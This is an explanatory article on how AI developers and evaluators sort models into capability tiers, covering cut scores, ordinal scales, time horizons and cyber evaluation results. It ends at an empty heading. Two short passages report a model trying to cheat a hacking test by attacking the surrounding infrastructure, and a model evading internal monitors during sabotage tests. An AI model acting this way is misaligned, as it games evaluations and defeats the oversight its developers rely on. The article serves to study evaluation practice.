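# Capability level labels in AI evaluation: how models are sorted into tiers and what justifies the boundaries

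## What a capability level is

A capability level is one of several ordered categories that AI developers and public evaluators use to sort models by what the models can do. Developers usually publish the level, a word such as "High" or a number, in the safety report that accompanies a new model. The level often affects how a model is released. A company may release a model at one level as it is but require extra protections for a model at the next. Each level summarizes many test results and leaves out most of their detail.

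A capability level summarizes many test results in one word. OpenAI rated Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models it released in July 2026, "High" based on the results below and others. Sol scored 96.7% on the company's own set of 63 hacking challenges, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The security firm Irregular gave it 197 harder challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 5 of the 44 that Irregular rated Easy, 10 of the 77 rated Medium, 4 of the 67 rated Hard and none of the 9 rated Elite. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Sol attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts. It never completed the attack on a second simulated network that had more security built in.

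The smallest unit in such a list is the task, a piece of work with some way of checking whether the model succeeded. Many of OpenAI's hacking challenges hide a string of text, the "flag", which the model can retrieve only by breaking the program or code that protects it. A score is the number an evaluator gives for performance on a task or a whole test. The most common score is the success rate, the share of tasks or attempts that the model completes, and it depends heavily on what the evaluator counts. In Irregular's set of 11 long attack scenarios, Sol solved 7 (64%) at least once, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%. The first figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, and the second when the attacker has only one chance.

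All of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. To turn their scores into a capability level, someone has to draw a boundary between one level and the next. Some boundaries are defined in words, with no test score. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, puts a model at High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A boundary stated as a number on a test is called a cut score. OpenAI reports that all three GPT-5.6 models exceeded the High threshold on its hacking challenges, which makes sense only if some score on that test stands in for the written definition.

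Companies prefer different kinds of boundaries. Microsoft favors qualitative boundaries because they leave it some flexibility while the science of risk assessment is still developing, whereas xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the research nonprofit METR.

Suppose an evaluator gives each model 100 cybersecurity tasks and sets a cut score of 60. Models that complete at least 60 tasks are labeled "Capable", and the rest are labeled "Limited". A model that completes 60 tasks then gets a different label from one that completes 59, but the same label as one that completes 98.

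### Order without distance

Levels form an ordinal scale, which has an order but no fixed distance between neighbours. For example, the places in a race show who finished ahead of whom, but not whether the gap between two runners was a tenth of a second or a minute.

Averaging capability levels isn't meaningful because the levels only give an order. Suppose model A is Critical in cybersecurity and below High in biology, while model B is High in both. If we score below High as 0, High as 1 and Critical as 2, both models average 1. But any other increasing numbers would record the same order. With 0, 1 and 5, A averages 2.5 and B averages 1. With 0, 4 and 5, A still averages 2.5 but B averages 4, so B ranks higher.

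Replacing every number *x* on an ordinal scale with *f*(*x*), where *f* is any strictly increasing function, loses no information, because *x* < *y* exactly when *f*(*x*) < *f*(*y*). The replacement preserves which models are at or above a given level and which level is the middle one in a group of models, but it does not generally preserve averages or differences.

Subtracting levels also fails, and this matters more in practice. Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, were both rated High in cybersecurity, so the difference between their levels is zero. Yet Sol completed AISI's 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. In its own tests, Irregular found Sol only equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. The label doesn't show whether the true improvement was large or small.

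Task difficulty ratings are also ordinal, and they may not match how hard the tasks are for a model. Sol solved 11% of Irregular's Easy challenges and 13% of the Medium ones. With so few successes, the difference may well be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that solves Medium tasks has mastered Easy ones.

A level also applies to a model in one domain, not to the model as a whole. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment of the two models the company released that November. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. There is no common scale for comparing a Critical rating in one domain with a High rating in another.

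### Capability, risk, safeguards and computing power

Four things are commonly described in tiers, and people often confuse them. Capability is what a model can do. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, so it also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well the targets defend themselves. Safeguards are measures, such as access limits, refusals and monitoring, that reduce the harm a capable model could do. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model.

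OpenAI lists capabilities, their associated risks and the required safeguards in separate columns of one table. In the row for High capability in biology and chemistry, the capability is giving people with basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed. The associated risk is that terrorist attacks with known agents become more likely and more frequent. The safeguards are security controls, plus protections against misuse that must be in place before outsiders get the model. Inferring each column from the one before it requires further assumptions, for instance about how many people want such a weapon and what else stops them.

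GPT-6 Astra has a high capability level but, in OpenAI's judgement, a low risk of severe harm with its safeguards in place. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed the model at Critical in cybersecurity, the company's top level, which no earlier model had reached. It also judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, and it released the model broadly two days later.

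Astra's ranking on tendencies also differed from its ranking on abilities. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from a hacking test to build simulations in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark's environment. Astra never tried, although it was the better hacker of the two.

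The developer still makes the judgement about risk, which is harder to check than the capability finding. Testers can check whether an exploit works, but the adequacy of safeguards depends on attacks that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

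Training compute is further removed from harm than the other three, because it measures an input. Lawmakers like it because a developer can calculate it before running any tests. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. But compute is a loose guide to capability. OpenAI placed all three sizes of GPT-5.6 at High in cybersecurity, although smaller models ordinarily take less compute to train.

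### The vocabularies in use

Four of the six organisations in the table write rules for their own models. The other two are AISI and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. AISI sorts its cybersecurity tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them, and the OECD rates the state of AI as a whole against human abilities.

Some companies are changing their scales. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, though the company still used the same two words in November. Anthropic (2026) has issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy this year, and the first was a complete rewrite. In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) to introduce "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains. These are lower than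 its older Critical levels, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that they prompt assessment and protective measures before a model reaches Critical.

| Organisation | Labels | What the scale grades | Number of levels | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | Capability, by domain | Three, counting the unnamed level below High | Version 2, April 2025; in use November 2026 |
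| Anthropic, capability thresholds | Descriptions, such as novel chemical or biological weapons production | Capability, by domain | Two for each threshold: crossed or not | 3.3, May 2026 |
| Anthropic, ASL standards | ASL-2, ASL-3 | Safeguards | Open-ended numbering | As in 2.2, May 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked (some domains), Critical | Capability, by domain | Two kinds of named level | 3.1, April 2026 |
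| Microsoft, as quoted by METR | Low, medium, high, critical | The "risk level" of a capability | Four | As of December 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert | Difficulty of cybersecurity tasks | Four | "Expert" tasks in use July 2026 |
| OECD | 1 to 5 | The state of AI in each of nine areas of ability | Five | June 2025 |

The same label can mean different things in different rows. By the definitions that METR quotes, a model that gives scientists with doctorates meaningful help towards a novel biological weapon, but gives beginners none, would be High at Microsoft. It would miss OpenAI's High, which concerns beginners and known weapons, but might meet OpenAI's Critical, which covers experts and highly dangerous new agents. A model that makes it much easier for an unskilled person to build and deliver a known weapon would be Critical at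 Microsoft and High at OpenAI. The companies divide the same risks differently, and neither is mistaken, but a reader who compares their labels directly will get the order of these two models wrong.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework used "critical" for the point at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. This is closer to OpenAI's High level, which covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, than to its Critical level, which requires a new kind of threat.

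Numbered labels don't always describe a model's capabilities either. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, "CBRN-3" was a capability threshold that a model could reach, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while "ASL-3" was a standard of safeguards for the company to meet. Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+" likewise grades how well the company protects a model from theft. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mixes the terms in another way, by requiring developers to define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of capabilities.

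### Why reports use levels

Capability levels are appealing partly because they are easy to remember. A minister, journalist or customer can remember that a model is rated High in cybersecurity more easily than its success rate on 197 challenges across four grades of difficulty.

A stronger reason for using levels is that they let a company commit itself in advance. A boundary that obliges someone to act is a capability threshold, and METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared. OpenAI's earlier framework had a "medium" level, which its o1-preview model reached. The company then reduced its scale to two thresholds that, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "map to specific operational commitments". High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development as well. OpenAI wrote those rules in April 2025,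 nearly sixteen months before it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A company that writes a rule before knowing which model it will affect has less opportunity to shape the rule around that model. This protection is only partial, because the company can also rewrite its own rules. Public authorities have begun to ask for thresholds too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

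Levels also suit release decisions. At any given time a company either releases a model or holds it back, so it has to turn success rates that can fall anywhere from 0 to 100% into a yes or a no. If it doesn't publish a boundary, it still makes this conversion, but outsiders can't see how. Levels are less useful for the many decisions that offer more than two options. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, for example, it planned to make the model generally available but at first open advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers. A scale with two or three levels gives little help in choosing among such arrangements.

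## How test results are turned into a level

Evaluators turn test results into a capability level using a formula, expert judgement, or a mix of the two. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one of the simpler formulas, which combines the results of many attempts at tasks of different difficulty into one number.

### Reading a level off a curve

The evaluator starts by sorting tasks into grades of difficulty. Strawman challenges, the lowest of Irregular's five grades, only check that a model can follow simple orders. Easy challenges should be within reach of a security practitioner with limited experience. Medium ones take several steps, such as exploiting more than one flaw together. Each grade is a range of scores on a difficulty scale called SOLVE. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, the score should depend only on the challenge, not on the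 person or AI attempting it. People still have to judge how hard each challenge is before the model attempts any of them.

The model then attempts every task several times, because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. For each grade, the evaluator calculates the percentage of successful attempts and plots it against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls through a middle range and ends near zero. Finally, the evaluator finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance. Irregular gives 10% as an example.

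Suppose a model has these results on five grades of difficulty:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 70% | 30% | 12% | 2% |

With a 10% rule, the model is at level 4, the highest difficulty at which it succeeds at least 10% of the time. With a 50% rule, it is at level 2. If a company calls models "Capable" from level 3 upwards and "Limited" below that, the same attempts make this model Capable under the 10% rule and Limited under the 50% rule. The label changes from Capable to Limited once the required success rate is above 30%.

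If an evaluator joins the points with straight lines, the curve crosses 10% at difficulty 4.2 and 50% at difficulty 2.5. These decimals look more precise than they are, because difficulty grades, like capability levels, only have an order.

Real results can be less tidy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with Sol on 226 challenges that use real software and hardware:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
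|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

A 10% rule puts both models at Hard, even though Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol only 34. A 50% rule separates them, with Astra at Easy and Sol below the bottom grade. A 35% rule gives Astra two possible levels, because its curve falls below 35% at Medium, rises above it at Hard and then drops to zero. Astra is at Easy if we take the first crossing and at Hard if we take the last. Irregular's method assumes a curve that doesn't rise with difficulty, so an evaluator with results like these needs an extra rule for which crossing to use, preferably written before the test.

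Sometimes the choice of required success rate makes no difference. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated network with stronger security than the 32-step one and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run and Sol failed in every attempt, so the Astra models would pass and Sol would fail at any required rate above zero.

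### Occasional and reliable success

A low required success rate, such as 10%, makes sense when one success is enough and failures do little harm. Someone hunting for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can let a model try all night and can easily check whether an exploit works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 65% after 10 attempts and 88% after 20.

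Reliability matters more when a failure has serious consequences. An intruder in a well-monitored network, for example, may lose access after a single mistake. Reliability also matters more when many steps must succeed in a row. A model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time completes all ten only 35% of the time, if the steps are independent and it can't retry. It matters more, too, when the user can't recognize a success, because retrying then helps less. A beginner with ten sets of laboratory instructions, one of them correct, may not be able to tell which one to use.

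Some evaluators require a higher pass rate than 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, includes Apollo Research's tests of whether the model could reason about itself and about other people's beliefs. Apollo called a capability "strong" if the model passed at least half of the hard tasks, "moderate" if it passed at medium difficulty and "weak" if it passed only the easy tasks. The ADeLe scales, which rate what each task demands, also use a 50% threshold.

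The calculation for repeated attempts assumed that the model had the same 10% chance of solving every task. But a model that always solved one task in ten and never solved the other nine would also average 10%, and giving it twenty attempts would be no better than giving it one. Real models fall between these two cases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from software tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. An agent running on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

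This matters most where a grade contains few tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks: 18 at the technical non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and only 8 at expert. AISI gives each model five attempts per task. A model that solved one expert task on all five attempts and never solved the other seven would average 12.5% on expert tasks. That would place it at the expert level under a 10% rule, although it would be more accurate to say that it could do one particular expert task. Readers can see the difference if a report gives results for each task, or at least both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once. For Astra on Irregular's long attack scenarios, those two figures were 59% and 90%.

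### Combining several results

Most capability levels rest on more than one test, so the evaluator also needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of tasks in finding software flaws, 45% in writing exploits for them, and 10% in moving through a network after breaking in. The evaluator calls a model Limited if it scores below 40%, Capable from 40%, and Advanced from 70%.

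| Rule | Figure that counts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The highest result decides | 80% | Advanced |
| The results are averaged | 45% | Capable |
| Every test must reach the boundary | 10% | Limited |

The right rule for combining test results depends on how the abilities work together. If each ability is dangerous by itself, the highest result should set the level, because a weakness in one area doesn't make a strength in another safer. If an attack needs all of them, the model should have to reach the boundary on every test, because the weakest ability limits the attack. An average works when strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. In an attack it often doesn't, since skill at finding flaws doesn't help an intruder who is stuck on the first machine.

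These rules also differ in how adding a test can change the level. If the highest result decides the level, an extra test can raise it but never lower it. The opposite is true if every test must reach the boundary. An average can move either way, so a developer could lower it by adding tests that its model does badly on.

Irregular combines the rules. An attacker can usually reach the same goal by several routes, each with its own minimum requirements. A model poses the risk if it meets every requirement for at least one route. In the example above, suppose that stealing data from a server exposed to the internet requires scores of 40% at finding flaws and 40% at writing exploits, both of which the model meets. Taking over a whole company network also requires 40% at moving through it, and the model falls short of that. This approach gives a separate answer for each kind of attack, which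 seems more useful than any of the three labels in the table. But someone has to list the routes first, and the answer is wrong if they miss one.

Written definitions express the same rules with "and" and "or". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the company's rulebook, rated a model High in cybersecurity if it could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets by itself, or if it could carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. It rated a model Low if the model's help was meaningful only for work such as translation and the model could not carry out parts of an attack in any meaningful way. Both definitions favour the higher level, because a model needed to meet only one of the conditions for High and stopped being Low if it failed either of the conditions for Low.

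### GPT-4o's persuasion rating

The 2023 framework also covered persuasion, and OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o in that category combined quite mixed results into one label. A model was Low if its content was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. It was Medium if it matched typical human content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with an ordinary person. High meant it matched someone who could change opinion across a whole country, and Critical meant it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

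OpenAI tested text and voice separately. For text, it compared how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics with how much articles by professional writers did. According to OpenAI's system card, the AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human material in 3 of 12 cases. For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by people, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips.

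OpenAI had registered its persuasion thresholds before the studies. By those thresholds, GPT-4o's voice was Low risk and its text "marginally" crossed into Medium. OpenAI gave persuasion as a whole the higher rating, Medium, and combined the categories in the same way. GPT-4o was Low in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, but its overall rating was Medium because, under OpenAI's framework, a model's overall rating was its highest in any category. If an overall Medium had required at least Medium in every category, GPT-4o would have been rated Low on the same evidence.

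The Medium rating for text is easier to defend than it looks from "3 of 12". The written definition required only content as persuasive as typical human writing, and OpenAI compared the model with professionals. A model that roughly equals professional writers meets that definition even if it never beats them. The voice results are harder to classify, because the definition of Medium also mentions a conversation with an ordinary person, and it is unclear whether 65% of a person's effect counts as "comparable". OpenAI evidently set its thresholds above that figure, but the text of the card doesn't give their values, so a reader can't check how close the result came.

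*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) argues that the word "Medium" may spread more easily in public than the qualification "marginally". This seems right, since the overall label doesn't show which category it came from, so someone who saw only "Medium" could reasonably think GPT-4o was moderately dangerous at hacking.

The rating did little to restrict OpenAI, since the framework allowed it to release models rated Medium or below. OpenAI would have found it harder to be so cautious with a marginal result between Medium and High. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. One researcher quoted in the article, Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, thought OpenAI might now handle persuasion through its usage rules or treat it as a matter for society and regulators.

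### Judging a model against a written description

OpenAI's present framework relies more on judgement. Staff compile the test results, and anything that affects how to interpret them, in a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. Samadi notes that whether a model has reached a threshold is then decided by a "holistic judgement" of all the evidence, including how robust the tests were. Anthropic relies on judgement even more. It acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance exactly which evaluations will be decisive, and asks for a strong written argument instead.

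OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. This description doesn't set a success rate, so somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

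OpenAI put Astra at Critical, using its own tests as well as Irregular's, but the evidence could support different readings. Irregular found that Astra could exploit a new flaw in a widely used database, which would let an attacker on the network run commands on the server. Astra also broke into a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such an attack. Astra solved no Elite challenge, and Irregular concluded that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, which a strict reader could take as evidence against Critical.

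Small changes in wording can have the same effect as changing a cut score. The 2023 framework required exploits "across all software projects", while the current one requires them in "many" hardened systems. A single program that Astra could not break would have counted against a Critical rating by that route under the old wording, but may not matter under the new one.

Judgement has a clear advantage over a formula here. A 10% rule applied to Irregular's results would have put Sol and Astra at the same level, while OpenAI put them at different ones. A formula uses only the successes and failures, but experts can also consider what the model broke into and how realistic the conditions were. They can discount a broken task or a success that relied on a shortcut.

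Outsiders can't repeat an expert panel's judgement as they can a calculation. Anyone with the task results can recompute a formula and check the company's result, but two panels can read the same level description and the same results and disagree, with no obvious way to tell which is wrong. This is a bigger worry when the panel works for the company that wants to release the model. A company can limit the problem by using a formula to trigger a review and publishing the reasons whenever its experts choose a different level from the one the formula gives.

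### Time horizons

Some evaluators report a continuous measure, the time horizon, instead of levels. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. METR, which developed the measure for software tasks, says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

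The method resembles Irregular's, with human time in place of grades of difficulty. METR fits a smooth curve to each model's results, in which the probability *p* of completing a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*: *t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>. At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the bracket equals ¼, so the horizon is shorter by an amount that depends on β.

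The gap can be very large. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, for which the formula gives a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes and a 10% horizon of more than 400 hours. The longest tasks in METR's set take less than 30 hours, so no evidence supports the 10% figure, and Irregular's suggested rate would be unusable here. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

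A time horizon keeps differences that a label would hide, and it uses a unit most people understand. But someone still has to choose the reliability level at which it is measured. If a regulator set a boundary at eight hours, Opus 4.6 would be well above it at 50% reliability and far below it at 80%.

The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled. The 50% horizon fell because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens that horizon. With other reasonable curves, METR found 50% horizons up to 35% shorter for recent models and 80% horizons up to twice as long.

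AISI uses the same approach for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on 80% reliability and allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. With that limit, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in its set.

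In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it revised the 80% figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raises the implied growth per year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models that AISI tested later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

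Other groups have found similar rates with different settings. AISI calculated from METR's results that horizons on software tasks were doubling every 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research that found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using 50% reliability and a limit of 2 million tokens. The study put the horizons of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours. That figure isn't directly comparable with an 80% horizon from AISI because the reliability, token limit and tasks all differ.

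By the spring of 2026, AISI's tasks were too easy to measure the best models precisely. Only six took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. When a model never fails, its curve never drops to 80%, so the horizon could be 12 hours or far longer.

The token limit is also a choice. AISI acknowledges that 2.5 million tokens is low and understates what the models can do. It allowed up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and results would probably have kept improving with more. AISI keeps the lower limit on its shorter tasks so that it can compare models over time, and because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

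## What a level is measured against

A level also needs a reference point to compare the model with. Time horizons, for example, rate a model by how long human experts take to do the tasks it can complete. Most capability levels use one of four reference points: human skill, other models, a described task, or harm in the world.

Suppose an evaluator tests the hacking ability of a model, M. M solves 60% of a set of tasks for which people usually need ten years of experience, while the best earlier model solved 45%. M also takes over an undefended, simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. With M's help, 30% of beginners break into a practice server, compared with 10% of beginners who use only a search engine.

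| Reference point | Level M might get | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Human skill | "Expert" | M often succeeds at tasks that people usually need long experience to do |
| Other models | "State of the art" | M did better on this test than any earlier model |
| A described task | "Can take over an undefended network" | M can do this task under these conditions |
| Harm | "Significant help to beginners" | M would let some people do damage that they couldn't do before |

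All four levels could be correct at once. But the fourth also depends on who uses M and what they attack, so it doesn't follow from the other three.

### Human skill

The glossary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sets out the experience behind each of the four levels AISI uses for cybersecurity tasks:

| Level | Experience in cybersecurity | Examples |
|---|---|---|
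| Technical non-expert | Little or none, but some technical skill | Data analysts, engineers |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or a specialist in one area | Ransomware developers, analysts who monitor networks for attacks |
| Expert | At least 10 years | Veterans with deep knowledge of several kinds of attack and defence |

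AISI defines its second level, apprentice, inconsistently. An apprentice has one to three years of experience in the report's glossary but less than one year in its summary.

Policy researchers have extended the scale upwards. Their version runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state), with an individual expert at 4 and a moderately resourced state at 5. The top two levels depend on more than skill, because a state's hackers also have colleagues, money and time. A model could match the skill of every person in a state's hacking unit and still achieve less than the unit does.

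In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks. AISI found that they first averaged above 20% at the end of 2024 and reached 50% in the third quarter of 2025. No model completed an expert-level task until the second quarter of 2025.

The figures for spring 2026 are much higher. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's results a few weeks later put GPT-5.5 at 71.4% on expert tasks and 99% on practitioner tasks. The same article gives Mythos Preview 68.6% on expert tasks. Mythos Preview is ahead of GPT-5.5 on the earlier figure and behind it on the later one, so these results don't reliably rank the two models. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on each practitioner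 or expert task, twenty times the limit for the two easier levels, so the expert figures partly reflect a larger token budget.

A score of 73% on expert-level tasks doesn't show that a model is as good as an expert. AISI grades these tasks by the skill a person would need, so the grade doesn't measure how often a real expert would succeed. In biology, AISI gave people the same test as the models. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its open-ended questions. By 2025 the best models exceeded that by up to 60%, for a score of about 61%, which is well above the experts' score but still means getting about four questions in ten wrong.

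One problem with using years of experience to measure difficulty is that years describe a person's career rather than a task. Two tasks may both need ten years' experience, one because it depends on obscure facts and the other because it takes weeks of careful judgement. They get the same level, even though a model may know the facts from its training data and be bad at the judgement.

The other problem is that models' abilities are uneven. AISI acknowledges that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. In 2025, models beat experts at answering biology questions and troubleshooting laboratory experiments, but they struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. A person who can do an expert's hardest tasks can usually do the routine ones too, but this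 is much less safe to assume of a model.

The main argument for human levels is that people understand them, since almost everyone knows roughly what ten years of experience means. Human ability also changes slowly, so the scale stays fixed while models improve. These are good reasons to use human levels in public reports, but they don't answer either objection. A reader who learns that Model M is at the expert level still shouldn't conclude that it could do an expert's job. AISI warns that even its expert-level tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps across several machines.

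### The whole range of human ability

The OECD has tried to cover the full range of human ability with its nine AI Capability Indicators, from language and vision to social interaction. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of that human ability.

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales over five years, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Some reviewers assessed the whole framework and others a single scale. The experts used formal tests where these existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. In areas with few good tests, such as creativity and social interaction, they relied more on their own judgement.

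Each level has a written description, often with typical tasks. For language, OECD experts gave keyword search as a typical task for level 1 and essay scoring for level 3. For social interaction, an AI at level 4 could attract a waiter's attention or decide when to interrupt a group.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires AI to show most of the aspects in a level's description "consistently and reliably" to reach that level. The experts rated language at level 3 under this rule, although they thought the leading models reasoned poorly, made things up and couldn't learn as they went along. They found a few vision systems with some level 4 abilities but kept vision at level 3 because those abilities weren't reliable enough. The OECD's account of its method is stricter, requiring AI at a given level to be able to reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. If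 the experts had applied that rule, language would probably have stayed at level 2.

The experts gave level 3 to language, vision, creativity, and knowledge, learning and memory. They gave level 2 to the other five areas: social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects and robotics. The OECD explains that the ratings cluster in the middle because the experts put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper levels. A middle rating therefore doesn't mean that AI is about halfway to human ability. The top level is fixed at human ability, but the experts chose the levels below it based on the AI of the time.

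Because the ratings cover AI as a whole, they may not describe any particular product. The experts rated creativity at level 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a 2017 program that found surprising strategies in board games, though they considered language models typical of level 2. In social interaction, they put both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2. GPT-4o had strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

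The OECD published these ratings in June 2025, but they describe AI in November 2024. At that time, the best models were completing just over 20% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks. By spring 2026, they were completing about 70% of the expert-level ones. The OECD planned a first update to the ratings for the beginning of 2026.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades AI systems by comparing them with people. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scheme grades breadth separately from performance, so a system could be Superhuman at one narrow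 task without being Superhuman in general. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that, for general ability, "Levels of AGI" placed the leading language models at Emerging and found no public system that was Competent.

Percentiles have an advantage over written descriptions because an evaluator could check them by giving people and models the same test. But the result depends on which people take it. If Model M does better than half of professional hackers, it probably does better than almost all adults, so it could be Competent or Virtuoso depending on the comparison group. Aguilera Briones points out that any claim that AI beats the average person also depends on the choice of tasks and on how much access and effort each side gets. The OECD objects that the Superhuman level is too abstract to measure in practice. It acknowledges a related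 problem with its own scales, some of which compare AI with average people and others with experts.

### Other models

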